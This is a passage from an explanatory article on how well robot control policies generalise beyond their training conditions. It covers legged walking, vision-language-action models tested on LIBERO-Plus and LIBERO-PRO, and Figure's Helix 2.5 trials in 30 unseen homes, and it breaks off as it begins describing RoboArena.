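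Wider ranges alone might not have solved this, and they can make ordinary walking worse. In the 2025 version of the paper, the error in forward speed was 0.20 m/s with ranges tuned for the robot, 0.27 m/s with wider ones and 0.35 m/s with narrower ones.

Other humanoid tests change the size of an obstacle. *SSR* (2026) reports high success rates, over 20 real trials per terrain, on a 90 cm gap and a 45 cm platform that were not in training. The robot also completed a 1.3 km walk through an industrial heritage park. In *Watch Your Step* (2026), a G1 slowed and lowered its body before jumping down a 0.6 m drop that was outside its training range. Both robots had practised on similar but smaller obstacles.

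High success rates can also come from familiar terrain. The robot in *World-Model-Augmented Visual Locomotion for Humanoids on Foothold-Constrained Terrain* (2026) succeeded in 37 of 40 real trials on stepping stones, stairs, gaps and beams after training only in simulation. But the simulation included these kinds of terrain, and the researchers had not yet tested the robot on irregular ground outdoors. *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) reports four minutes of walking over stairs and flat ground without a fall, but its robot used separate policies for stairs, platforms and running.

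### Why walking transfers better than handling

Walking on firm ground is relatively easy to simulate because most of the contact is between the feet and a surface. A few properties, such as friction, slope and load, account for much of what can vary. A Rubik's Cube has 26 outer pieces that press on one another, bend slightly and jam when a face is out of line. Akkaya and colleagues thought they could not simulate it accurately. Cloth, food and cables would be harder still. Walking on loose sand is also hard to simulate, which suggests that the difficulty lies partly in the physics of contact.

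Walking also requires less recognition. ANYmal did not have to identify the ground as mud or moss, whereas the robot hand needed the position of the cube and the angle of every face. The hand's policy did much worse when those angles came from cameras. A robot that tidies a kitchen must also tell a cup from a bowl in a cluttered scene, and a simulator used to train it would have to reproduce the appearance of many kitchens. Developers may instead collect data in real homes.

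Mistakes in walking are also often easier to correct. A legged robot that stumbles may recover on its next step, but a hand that drops the cube usually cannot pick it up again.

In *Introducing Helix 02*, Figure AI, which supplied BMW's humanoid, describes a robot control system with three layers. The first handles balance and coordination, and learned to imitate over 1,000 hours of human movement. The second turns camera images and touch into target positions for the joints, and the third interprets scenes and instructions. Figure describes only the first as trained entirely in simulation. It published a video of the robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher for four minutes, but no success rates.

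### Generalisation or wider coverage?

Lee and colleagues say the robot never encountered mud or snow in training. A sceptic can reply that the policy receives joint angles and body movements as input, not "mud". Mud makes a foot slip, drag or stick, and the simulated robot had already dealt with slippery ground, random pushes and steps that caught its feet. If the sensor readings were similar, the readings from mud were inside the policy's training distribution. In the notation used earlier, p(x) can be above zero for the readings x that mud produces, even if no simulated world contains mud.

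Kamohara's results fit this explanation, since the policy trained on rigid ground failed at speeds where sand produces forces that rigid ground does not. Lee and colleagues also assumed when designing their training that a policy can interpolate between similar terrains, which is a more modest ability than coping with something entirely different.

The case for real generalisation depends largely on the policy's memory. A policy that can use its memory to work out the present conditions need not have practised under every set of conditions it meets. Tests on the robot hand show that its policy did this to some extent. But when Akkaya and colleagues read the cube's size and mass from the policy's memory, they used values within the training ranges, so those tests don't show whether the inference works outside those ranges.

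To separate the two explanations, researchers could train several policies for the same time and compare them on new combinations of values inside the training ranges, on values increasingly far outside those ranges, and on effects the simulator lacks, such as ground that flows. If training works only by covering the conditions the robot later meets, performance should drop steeply near the edges of the ranges. If it teaches something more general, performance should decline slowly, and varying one property in training should also help the robot handle changes in properties that were kept fixed. The researchers would also have to compare the robot's real sensor readings with those from training, because an unfamiliar surface can produce familiar readings.

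Researchers have done parts of this test. *DADP* (2026) tests simulated robots separately on new combinations of values inside the training ranges and on values outside them. *Learning Terrain Aware Bipedal Locomotion via Reduced Dimensional Perceptual Representations* (2025) raises the upper limits of its terrain settings by 20% and reports that the policy still did well, but this is a small step beyond the training range.

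Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Beyond Domain Randomization*. They gave a 19 kg two-legged robot a 15 kg load or put it on ground with a friction coefficient of 0.25. The narrow training ranges went only up to 3 kg and down to a coefficient of 0.4, while the wide ones covered both test conditions. The table gives the share of ten-second segments the robot completed in simulation, averaged over three training runs.

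| Training | 15 kg load | Slippery ground |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow ranges | 3% | 54% |
| Wide ranges | 0% | 0% |
| Wide ranges, with conditions inferred from recent movement | 70% | 95% |
| Narrow ranges, then adaptation to the new condition | 97% | 99% |

The wide-range policy remained stable by walking on its knees, which Dai and colleagues counted as failure because they required upright walking. Training on a wide range of conditions was therefore not enough without a way to infer them. But the policy that inferred the conditions was still working within its training ranges. The narrow-range policy was the one working outside its ranges, and it nearly always failed with the load but completed about half the segments on slippery ground.

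The adapted policy did best because it had new data. Dai and colleagues collected about 30 minutes of movement data under each new condition, used it to correct a learned model of the robot's physics, and continued training the policy inside that model. On the real robot, the narrow-range policy failed all five trials in each condition. After adaptation, it succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on oiled ground.

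They report no real-robot trials of the wide-range policies, so their experiment does not show whether ANYmal's success in mud came from more than the range of conditions covered in training. No published study appears to have run the full comparison on real robots, including the check on sensor readings. Until one does, wider training coverage combined with inference from recent movement is the simpler explanation for most of these results.

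## Robot models tested with moved cameras, objects and instructions

Handling objects is hard to simulate accurately, so developers often train robot arms on demonstrations rather than in simulation. A demonstration is a recording of the camera images and the robot's movements at each moment of a task, usually made while a person steers the robot. Many of the newest systems trained this way are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output the robot's next movements.

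### How a vision-language-action model learns

OpenVLA, an openly available model from 2024, is a typical example. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, summarise its training, which has four main steps:

1. The developers start with a model that has already trained on images and text.
2. They divide the range of each component of a movement, such as how far the hand goes forward, into 256 intervals. Each interval takes the place of a rarely used entry in the model's vocabulary, so the model can output a movement as if it were a few words.
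3. The model pretrains on more than 970,000 recordings from many kinds of robot. It learns to predict the movement in the recording from the image and the instruction.
4. The developers fine-tune it on a smaller set of demonstrations for one robot and its tasks.

A later version, OpenVLA-OFT, adds a camera on the robot's wrist and outputs movements as ordinary numbers, several at a time. For each number, its training error is

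error = |demonstrated movement − predicted movement|

This formula measures only how closely the policy matches the demonstrator. It does not account for whether the robot completes the task or what the robot should do after a mistake.

### Why small errors compound

Suppose a policy makes a mistake in at most a fraction ε of the situations its demonstrations cover. After a mistake, the gripper may be somewhere the demonstrator never put it, and the policy has no example of how to get back. In the worst case, every later step is wrong too. If the first mistake comes at step t of a task with T steps, there are then T − t + 1 bad steps. The chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is at most ε, so

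expected bad steps ≤ ε · [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = ε · T(T + 1)/2

The upper bound on a policy's expected number of bad steps grows roughly as εT², where ε is the chance of a mistake at each step and T is the number of steps in the task. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a bound of this form in 2010. With one mistake per thousand steps, the bound is about 20 bad steps for a 200-step task and about 80 for a 400-step task. A policy that always recovered immediately would average only 0.2 and 0.4 bad steps, respectively.

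Developers can reduce the problem by including examples of robots recovering from mistakes in the training data, as the company Physical Intelligence did for its model π0. Predicting several movements at once also helps, because the policy makes fewer decisions, but the robot then moves for longer without checking its cameras.

*RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated robot arm on 1,000 sequences of five instructions, in surroundings that were part of its training. The arm completed the first task in 88.9% of sequences and all five in 57.1%. In sequences that had not yet failed, it succeeded on each later task 88–90% of the time, about the same rate as on the first. Each sequence ended at the first failure, so the test did not measure whether the arm could recover from one.

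The bound also assumes that the robot starts in familiar conditions. If somebody moves the camera, every image may be unfamiliar from the first step, and ε is no longer small.

### LIBERO and its near-identical test scenes

Most developers of these models report results on LIBERO, a 2023 set of simulated tabletop tasks for studying how robots carry knowledge from one task to another. It has four suites of ten tasks (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long), with 50 demonstrations per task. OpenVLA succeeds in 76.5% of trials, and OpenVLA-OFT in about 97%.

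Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the usual LIBERO test repeats the training tasks, with the same instructions, objects, backgrounds and goals. Only the objects' starting positions differ, and by too little for a person to notice. A LIBERO score therefore estimates err(P), the error on the training distribution, and provides almost no information about other conditions.

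### Seven kinds of change

Fei and colleagues built LIBERO-Plus by changing one thing at a time in LIBERO's tasks, and tested policies trained on the original scenes. The table gives success rates for OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and a version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera.

| What changes | Example | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | No wrist camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Up to twice as far away | 0.8% | 56.4% | 10.4% |
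| Robot's starting pose | Different joint angles | 3.5% | 31.9% | 38.7% |
| Wording | A longer, chattier instruction | 23.0% | 79.5% | 70.5% |
| Lighting | Another colour or direction | 8.1% | 88.7% | 76.8% |
| Background | A brick wall for a painted one | 34.8% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| Image quality | Blur or fog | 15.2% | 75.8% | 49.9% |
| Object layout | Extra objects, or a moved target | 28.5% | 74.2% | 69.9% |
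| All 10,030 variants | | 15.6% | 69.6% | 55.8% |

Fei and colleagues began with 14,000 variants and removed those that all or most of their models solved, which lowers the scores a little. On the full set, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 59.7% of the time with a moved camera and 37.2% with a new starting pose, so the removal explains only a small part of the model's fall from 97%.

OpenVLA-OFT performs well under new lighting and backgrounds, where the demonstrated movements still work. Its success rate falls by about two-thirds from a new starting pose, which requires different movements. Moving the camera doesn't change which movements are right, but a policy may have learned to link each place in the image to a certain reach. After the move, the same place in the image corresponds to a different place on the table.

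The wrist camera reduces this problem because it moves with the hand, and moving the outside camera does not affect it. It also seems to explain much of the models' robustness to lighting changes. Success fell to nearly zero when Fei and colleagues replaced all the images with black frames, but three models with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43–67% of trials when they blacked out only the outside camera.

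### Memorised movements and ignored instructions

The layout category includes both adding objects to the table and moving the target object. Fei and colleagues found that the extra objects hardly affected several of the models, but moving the target caused many more failures.

In LIBERO-PRO, Zhou and colleagues tested robot models in simulation after changing the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instructions, the goal or the surroundings. When an object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place in the simulator's coordinates, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 dropped sharply to zero. The newer π0.5, which had more varied training data, still succeeded sometimes at distances up to about 0.4 units. With changed positions in the Goal suite, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time, while OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded.

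A policy that misses a moved object has not necessarily memorised its movements, since it may have located the object but misjudged the reach. Zhou and colleagues report stronger evidence of memorisation. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the robot still reached for the place where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on nothing. When they put a can of alphabet soup there instead, the robot picked up the soup. These are individual examples, and the researchers do not say how often each occurred.

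Similarly, the policies appear to tolerate new wording because they often ignore the instruction. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the Object suite, and its success fell substantially only on the Long suite. When they kept the scene but named a different object in the instruction and the goal, success fell nearly to zero because the robot usually carried out the original task. For example, it picked up the alphabet soup when told to pick up the butter. In Zhou and colleagues' trials, a policy given "xxx" as its instruction made almost the same movements as it did with the real instruction.

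If a scene always appears with the same instruction in training, a policy can reproduce every demonstration without using the instruction, just as Marcus's network could reproduce every even number without copying the last digit.

A robot policy may score well on reworded instructions because it understands the new wording or because it ignores the instructions entirely. Only a test that pairs the same scene with several goals can tell these explanations apart.

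### Combined changes

Zhou and colleagues also tested compositional generalisation, the ability to combine known skills. The policy could put a bowl on the stove or turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when asked to do one and then the other. Instead, it replayed fragments of familiar movements.

Fei and colleagues studied a different kind of combination, in which two conditions change at once. They ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times for each single change and each pair. Let s₀ be the success rate with no change, s₁ and s₂ the rates with each change alone, and s₁₂ the rate with both. Their measure of the interaction is negative exactly when

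s₁₂ / s₀ < (s₁ / s₀) · (s₂ / s₀)

In other words, the pair does more harm than one would expect from multiplying the separate losses. As an illustration, OpenVLA-OFT's rates on the larger set were 97.1% with no change, 59.7% with a moved camera and 37.2% with a new starting pose. Multiplying the losses predicts a success rate of

97.1% × (59.7 / 97.1) × (37.2 / 97.1) = 22.9%

Fei and colleagues found that the measure was consistently negative for the pairs they tested, so even this kind of prediction tends to be too optimistic. A real room usually differs from the training scenes in several ways at once, so success rates for single changes probably overstate how well a robot will do there.

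### When more fine-tuning makes a policy worse

Further training can raise a policy's LIBERO score while making the policy less able to cope with changes. In *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0 on LIBERO for 30,000 steps and tested it every 5,000. Its success on ordinary LIBERO rose almost continuously, but its success on LIBERO-PRO rose at first and then fell.

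They also measured how often the network's internal representation of a movement could be matched to the right instruction. This accuracy was 62.7% before fine-tuning, dropped early in fine-tuning, partly recovered and then declined again. Across the six checkpoints, its rank correlation with success on LIBERO-PRO was 0.943, which means the two rankings differ only in the order of one neighbouring pair. Six checkpoints from one model are little evidence for a general law, and both measures could depend on something else that changes during training.

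Xu and colleagues therefore added a training term that keeps the representation of a movement close to that of its instruction. This raised success on every kind of change in LIBERO-PRO. On a real two-armed robot, they report an improvement of up to 21.5% in conditions not seen in training, including new backgrounds, new objects and new pairings of known objects with known destinations.

### Adding the changes to the training data

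Training on changed scenes is a more direct remedy. Fei and colleagues replayed LIBERO's demonstrations in simulation with new camera positions, lighting, backgrounds and instruction wording, and with added image noise and objects. They kept more than 20,000 successful recordings and fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them. The training settings differed from the test settings, although a camera might be only 5° from a test position.

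Training on the new recordings raised total success from 67.9% to about 79.5%. With moved cameras, success rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. With changes to the robot's starting pose, which the new recordings did not vary, it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Training on one kind of change therefore did little to help with another. Most of the gain came from training on a wider range of cases, as it did when odd numbers were added to the copying network's examples.

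### LIBERO-Plus scores in 2026

Newer models do much better than older ones on LIBERO-Plus's changed scenes, even without training on those scenes. *SimpleMemVLA* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for policies fine-tuned only on standard LIBERO, from 15.6% for OpenVLA to 78.4% for the paper's own model, which uses recent video as a memory. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 77.3% for a model that reuses parts of its internal computation from earlier successes.

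The highest published total here is 87.8%, from *ΔWAM* (2026), a world action model that learns to predict how the scene will change as well as how to move. In ordinary video prediction, a network can predict the next image well without learning what the robot's movements do, because most of the image is background that stays the same.

To counter this, the developers alter each demonstrated movement slightly in eight ways and use a second network to predict the resulting videos. The differences between the videos show which parts of the predicted future depend on the movement, and ΔWAM gives extra weight to errors in those parts during training. It scored 87.8% with this weighting and 79.0% without it. Fast-WAM, an earlier world action model, scored 51.5%.

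| What changes | SimpleMemVLA | π0.5 | ΔWAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 76.9% | 75.4% | 60.9% |
| Robot's starting pose | 68.4% | 77.5% | 96.2% |
| Wording | 68.6% | 85.6% | 91.2% |
| Lighting | 96.4% | 96.9% | 86.8% |
| Background | 96.8% | 94.6% | 94.1% |
| Image quality | 74.2% | 89.7% | 96.4% |
| Object layout | 78.0% | 85.7% | 58.4% |
| Reported total | 78.4% | 85.7% | 87.8% |

The total for ΔWAM is hard to reconcile with the rest of its column. Weighting each rate by the number of variants that Fei and colleagues list for that category gives

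(1,599 × 60.9% + 1,550 × 96.2% + … + 1,525 × 58.4%) / 10,030 = 82.8%

The same calculation for π0.5 gives 85.6%, almost exactly its reported total. ΔWAM's developers may have tested a different mix of variants, but using the published counts, their model would rank below π0.5, which came out in 2025.

Models have improved greatly since OpenVLA. OpenVLA-OFT failed about two-thirds of the time from new starting poses, whereas ΔWAM fails fewer than one time in twenty. Moved cameras remain difficult, and none of the three models in the table succeeds more than 77% of the time with them. SimpleMemVLA does worse than OpenVLA-OFT on changed wording despite its higher total score, possibly because its movements depend on a sentence it writes about the current step. Misreading an instruction would then affect its performance more than that of a policy that ignores instructions.

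### How comparable the totals are

Physical Intelligence pretrained π0.5 on a large body of robot data, while ΔWAM started from a general video model and 100 hours of robot video. Their results are zero-shot only in that neither model had trained on LIBERO-Plus's changed scenes, but their earlier training may have included varied cameras and lighting.

The same model can also receive quite different scores. *ΔWAM* lists π0 at 53.6% as first published and 69.4% in a rerun. Most of the increase came from tests with moved cameras, where its success rate rose from 13.8% to 61.0%. MemoryVLA scores 70.2% in Yin and colleagues' table and 55.0% in Shi and colleagues', where a separate policy was trained for each of the four suites. Both gaps are larger than the differences between most of the leading models.

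Ma and colleagues came closer to reproducing a published result. They retrained the model ABot-M0 with a different language network and measured 80.0%, compared with the 80.5% that *ΔWAM* lists. Although the totals were close, their version scored about five points higher with moved cameras and seven points lower with new starting poses.

Sampling error accounts for very little of this. If a policy succeeds on 80% of 10,030 variants, the usual 95% margin is

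1.96 · √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,030) = 0.8 percentage points

*Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) samples 1,506 variants, which raises the margin to 2 points. Neither margin includes the variation between training runs, and Ma and colleagues trained their model only once. Sample sizes also differ among the LIBERO-PRO results. Zhou and colleagues ran 50 trials per task, while *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) used 20.

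### Do simulated scores predict real ones?

A model's strengths do not always carry over from one simulator to another. *ΔWAM* also reports results on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, which applies the same seven kinds of change to tasks for two-armed robots. With changed lighting, π0.5 succeeded in 49.6% of trials on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, compared with 96.9% on LIBERO-Plus. ΔWAM did worse on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus than on LIBERO-Plus with moved cameras (19.1% compared with 60.9%) but better with changed layouts (91.3% compared with 58.4%). The developers fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, so each comparison is between two policies built from the same starting model.

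Tests on physical robots also had mixed results. ΔWAM's developers trained it and π0.5 on the same demonstrations for each of several tasks, then changed the lighting or the table surface. They averaged task progress over three trials per condition.

| Task and model | Standard | Red light | Green light | New background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ingredients, π0.5 | 73% | 53% | 10% | 10% |
| Moving ingredients, ΔWAM | 63% | 73% | 60% | 60% |
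| Wiping a board, π0.5 | 57% | 50% | 27% | 10% |
| Wiping a board, ΔWAM | 80% | 53% | 33% | 20% |

In LIBERO-Plus, both models succeeded about 94% of the time with new backgrounds. On the real board, a new background cut ΔWAM's progress by three-quarters. Under changed lighting, π0.5 scored ten points higher than ΔWAM in the simulator, but ΔWAM did better under both coloured lights in both real tasks. Three trials are too few to measure each of these differences well, and coloured lamps may be a harsher change than most of those in the simulator. Still, a high simulated score for lighting or background did not guarantee good performance on these robots.

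In a larger real-robot test of 1,600 trials, Gao and colleagues used the taxonomy described earlier and found that openly available vision-language-action models often struggled when the meaning of the instruction changed, even though the models had been pretrained on huge amounts of text. Simulation alone therefore does not explain the failures to follow instructions in LIBERO.

Yin and colleagues tested two tasks both in simulation and on a real two-armed robot. In one, the robot covers coloured blocks and must later remember which cover hides which block. In the other, it must return a block to where it started. The success rates in simulation were 98% and 100%. After fine-tuning on 180 real demonstrations for the first task and 308 for the second, the real robot succeeded in 35 of 60 trials (58%) and 28 of 40 (70%). Most failures were mistakes of execution, such as missed grasps. Even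 after missing a grasp, the robot could identify the right covers, so the simulated results were a better guide to its memory than to its handling of the blocks.

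## Household robots in homes they have not seen

Tests in unfamiliar homes change many conditions at once, unlike most LIBERO-Plus tests. Physical Intelligence published one such test for its model π0.5 in April 2025, and Figure AI published a larger one for its model Helix 2.5 in September 2026. In both tests, the robots had trained on the tasks, and only the homes and objects were new.

### What π0.5 learned from

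Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe a model for wheeled robots with two arms. They recorded robots of this type doing housework for about 400 hours in about 100 homes. These recordings were the most relevant training data, but 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from other sources:

- Arms fixed to a surface did tasks in many other homes. They are lighter than the wheeled robots and easier to transport, so the researchers could take them to more places.
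- Several types of robot did tasks in laboratories, from folding shirts to grinding coffee beans.
- People labelled the steps in long recordings, for example "pick up the pillow", and the model learned to predict the label.
- Images from the web came with captions, questions and answers, or the locations of objects.

The second phase concentrated on the robot recordings from homes. It also added examples of a person talking a robot through a task step by step. When π0.5 receives an instruction such as "clean the bedroom", it writes the next step as text and then outputs one second of movement towards completing that step.

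Black and colleagues tested how well π0.5 performed when a person or another model chose its steps. It did worst with GPT-4, a general language model with no robot training. Even with an expert human choosing, it did slightly worse than when it chose its own steps, perhaps because it had learned which steps its movements could complete.

### π0.5 in new kitchens and bedrooms

The researchers tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data, and in mock kitchens and bedrooms where they could repeat a test under the same conditions. The robot had to put dishes in a sink, an item in a drawer or clothes in a laundry basket, usually with ten trials per task. In the mock rooms it also made a bed.

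The results measure task progress, not success rates. In the drawer task, the robot earned one point each for picking up the item, opening the drawer, putting the item inside and closing the drawer. Partial credit may explain why Black and colleagues describe consistent success in every home, while Physical Intelligence acknowledges in its announcement, *π0.5* (2025), that the model often makes mistakes. The robot had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, its arm sometimes blocked its view of the spill it was wiping, and it sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away.

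Policies tested on LIBERO often ignored their instructions, so Black and colleagues designed a test in which that would not work. They put five objects on the counter of an unseen kitchen and told the robot to move one of them, which they had placed further away than the rest. A policy that ignored the instruction would choose the right object only about 20% of the time. Some objects were new examples of familiar kinds, such as cups and scissors. Others belonged to kinds that were missing from the robot data, including a funnel and a pair of safety goggles. Physical Intelligence gives the results for the full model and for versions trained without one source of data:

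| Training data | Familiar kinds: right object chosen | Familiar kinds: success | New kinds: right object chosen | New kinds: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86% | 83% | 94% | 94% |
| No web data | 86% | 82% | 80% | 74% |
| No laboratory data from other robots | 74% | 67% | 67% | 49% |
| No data from fixed arms in homes | 66% | 57% | 33% | 31% |

The full model did better with new kinds of objects than with familiar ones, but the tests differed, because the robot had to put familiar objects in a sink or a drawer and new ones only in a drawer.

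The robot data contained no funnels, but the model had probably been trained on pictures of them, because photographs of funnels are common on the web. Removing the web data lowered success with new kinds of object by 20 percentage points and hardly changed it with familiar ones. Even the version without the web data started from a network already trained on web images. The result therefore shows that a robot can use knowledge from pictures to handle an object it has no recordings of, but not that it can handle something entirely unfamiliar.

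Removing the data from fixed arms hurt performance the most, although the robot in the test had a different body. This suggests that data collected in many homes by one kind of robot can help another. But removing a source also leaves less data overall, so the table can't show whether the variety of homes mattered or just the number of recordings.

### More homes or more demonstrations?

An earlier experiment separated the two. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 40,000 demonstrations from people doing the tasks with a hand-held gripper. They trained a separate policy for each task, starting with pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its mat. For the main comparison, they trained on data from up to 32 environments, each with its own object, and tested every policy in eight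 new environments, each with two new objects.

Testers gave up to three points for each step of a task, and the researchers divided the total by the maximum to get a score between 0 and 1. They found that the shortfall from a perfect score roughly followed a power law:

1 − score = β · X^α

Here X is the number of pairs of environment and object in the training data, β is a constant, and α is negative, so the shortfall shrinks as X grows. For the mouse task, the policy trained on 32 pairs scored 0.933, and the researchers predicted that a score of 0.99 would require 1,191 pairs. Together these two points imply

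α ≈ ln(0.010 / 0.067) / ln(1,191 / 32) ≈ −0.53

With this exponent, four times as many pairs cut the shortfall by about half. Further gains therefore require increasingly more data, and going from 0.933 to 0.99 takes 37 times as many pairs. The prediction is uncertain because Lin and colleagues fitted the curve to only six points. They left out any error that more data could never remove because they had too few points to estimate it.

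Repeating demonstrations in the same places helped much less than adding new environments. In one experiment with 16 environments and four objects in each, the researchers raised the number of demonstrations from 64 to 6,400, but performance stopped improving at about 800. With 32 environment-object pairs, performance levelled off at about 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per pair. Adding environments helped even when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same.

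Extra demonstrations in one kitchen are like extra even numbers for the copying network. Because the counter height and sink position never change, a policy can fit every demonstration with a reach that works only in that kitchen. Another hundred demonstrations there will not expose the mistake, but a few in a second kitchen might.

Lin and colleagues applied their recipe of 32 pairs and 50 demonstrations per pair to two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people collected all the data in one afternoon. In new environments, the policies succeeded in 87.5% of trials with the towel and 90% with the charger, compared with 85% for pouring water and 92.5% for the mouse task. These are averages over eight places. For pouring water, the standard deviation between places was 19 percentage points, so the success rate in a customer's kitchen could be much higher or lower than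 the average.

The tasks were short. Folding the towel, for example, meant bringing one edge over to the other. Housework takes longer and requires the robot to move around, so π0.5 is a harder test of the same idea. Black and colleagues trained versions of it on wheeled-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, with the same number of different training samples for each version. Average task progress on four chores in unseen mock homes generally rose with the number of locations. The 104-location version did about as well as a control trained on data from the test homes themselves.

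That is strong evidence that variety helps, because the control shows roughly how well this model can do when the home is not new. However, the result depended on the other training data. Compared with the full model, performance was much worse when the researchers trained only on the wheeled robots' recordings from the 104 locations, and significantly worse when they trained only on recordings from the test homes. A robot trained in the home where it is tested can therefore still do badly if it has too little other training data.

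### Learning from video of people

Sending robots to thousands of homes to collect demonstrations would be slow. One alternative is for people to record demonstrations with hand-held grippers, and *RDT2* scales up that method to more than 10,000 hours. Another is to learn from video of people doing ordinary chores. Such video is far more varied, but it does not record what a robot's joints should do, and a human hand differs from a gripper.

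*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that robots benefit from human video only after their model has been pretrained on enough different scenes, tasks and robot bodies. With that variety, adding human video nearly doubled performance in settings that appeared only in the human data.

Figure AI has prioritized data from humans. Figure's *Introducing Index* describes a dataset that the company collects directly from people through an app, after it tried to buy data and found the variety and quality too low. People record everyday actions with phones and wearable cameras, according to Леви's column *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* on the website of the Russian newspaper Kommersant. More than 86,000 people take part each week, and together they add about 35 minutes of video every second. At that rate, Index grows by about 50,000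 hours a day and would take less than 12 minutes to add as many hours as π0.5's wheeled robots recorded in total.

### Helix 2.5 in 30 rented homes

On 17 September 2026, Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put its robots to work there without any new training. The robots were Figure 03 humanoids running Helix 2.5, and they had three tasks. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) gives the rules, which Figure set before the trials began:

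| Task | What counted as success | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | One minute per toy |
| Folding towels | The four corners of each towel within about an inch of one another | Three minutes per towel |
| Making a bed | Pillows and both duvet corners in the top third of the bed, with the fabric smooth | One minute per pillow and per side of the duvet |

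Figure counted a trial as a success only if the robot completed the whole task without a person intervening for safety. For each task, Figure used the same version of the model in all 30 homes and did not use results from the evaluation to choose that version.

The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to Леви. For comparison, Figure tested a second policy with the same design and the same training on the three tasks, but without pretraining on Index. Most accounts report a 9% success rate for that policy, while Леви gives 8.3%. If it also had 420 trials, the difference is about three trials, too few to change the conclusion.

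"Zero-shot" has a limited meaning here. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese account of the company's write-up, explains that the robots had trained on tidying, folding and bed-making in other places but had no data for the 30 homes or the toys, towels and bedding in them. This is still an advance on the previous model, Helix 02, which Infobae says relied on data from the places where the robot would later work. The new model, Helix 2.5, also needed only half as much data for each task, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

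The objects may have been less new to the robot than they seem. An AI model and human reviewers checked that none of them appeared in the data for the three tasks, but the check Infobae describes did not extend to Index. With so much household video, Index must contain many similar towels and duvets. The success could therefore come from very wide coverage of ordinary homes, much as ANYmal's success in mud could come from wide coverage of slips and pushes. The result is still useful, since a buyer's towels would also resemble those in the dataset.

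### How to read the 56%

The usual 95% margin for 237 successes in 420 trials is about 5 percentage points. But trials in the same home share its rooms and furniture, so they are not fully independent. In the extreme case where every trial in a home had the same outcome, the 30 homes would amount to only 30 independent trials, and the margin would be

1.96 · √(0.564 × 0.436 / 30) = 18 percentage points

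Even that is far too small to explain the gap between 9% and 56%.

A strict rule for success also makes the gap look larger than it would under a measure such as task progress. Suppose the robot has to put away 14 toys, each toy has the same independent chance of ending up in the basket, and tidying has the same success rate as the overall average. The chance per toy is then

0.564^(1/14) = 96% with pretraining

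0.09^(1/14) = 84% without it

On these assumptions, a robot that loses one toy in 25 succeeds six times as often as one that loses about one in six. Nobody can rank Helix 2.5 against π0.5 from the published results, because a robot that left one toy on the floor in every trial would score zero under Figure's rules but well over 90% on a scale that gave points for each toy.

Both policies had identical task data, so the pretraining caused the improvement. But the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from human behaviour in particular and how much from earlier visual training of any kind, because the weaker policy started from random weights, with no earlier training on images. Such policies tend to do very badly. When Lin and colleagues trained the vision part of their water-pouring policy from scratch, it scored 0.03, compared with 0.90 when they started from a network already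 trained on ordinary images. Figure's 9% is therefore a low baseline. A fairer comparison would use a policy that started from an existing vision-language model, as Helix 02 did.

Figure's result is also hard to reconcile with the finding that human video helps only after varied robot pretraining. According to 腾讯科技, Helix 2.5 started from random weights and pretrained on Index alone. The much greater quantity of video or the closer match between a humanoid's body and a person's might explain the difference. Training a humanoid and a wheeled robot on the same human video could help to settle the question.

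Figure published about four hours of video from the homes. In one clip that 智东西 describes, the robot misses its grasp on the last item, changes its angle and tries again, much as Cartman retried its failed picks. In another, it folds four towels almost without error but takes more than five minutes.

Still, 56% is too low for a product. If a household asked for three chores a day and each had an independent 56% chance of success, the robot would finish all three on fewer than one day in five. The figure also treats all failures alike. A toy left under a sofa is a nuisance, but a fall that requires somebody to step in might injure a child. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* notes that Figure does not regard general humanoid robotics as solved. It also reports that 1X, a rival company, plans to handle unfamiliar chores by letting owners of its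 NEO robot book a remote expert to supervise them. Warehouses similarly pass difficult items to a person, but the remote expert can see inside the customer's home.

### Tests that outsiders can run

Figure chose the tasks, homes and rules, and ran the trials itself. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out that the results have not had independent peer review. Figure says it fixed the rules in advance and scored the trials blind, which would reduce the room for bias but would not show whether the rented homes were typical. They were all in one region, and a rental may contain less clutter than a family's home.

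Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, developed a way for outsiders to compare general robot policies. Seven universities took part, each with the same type of robot arm on a movable table. One comparison works as follows:

1. A central server picks two policies at random and does not reveal which they are.
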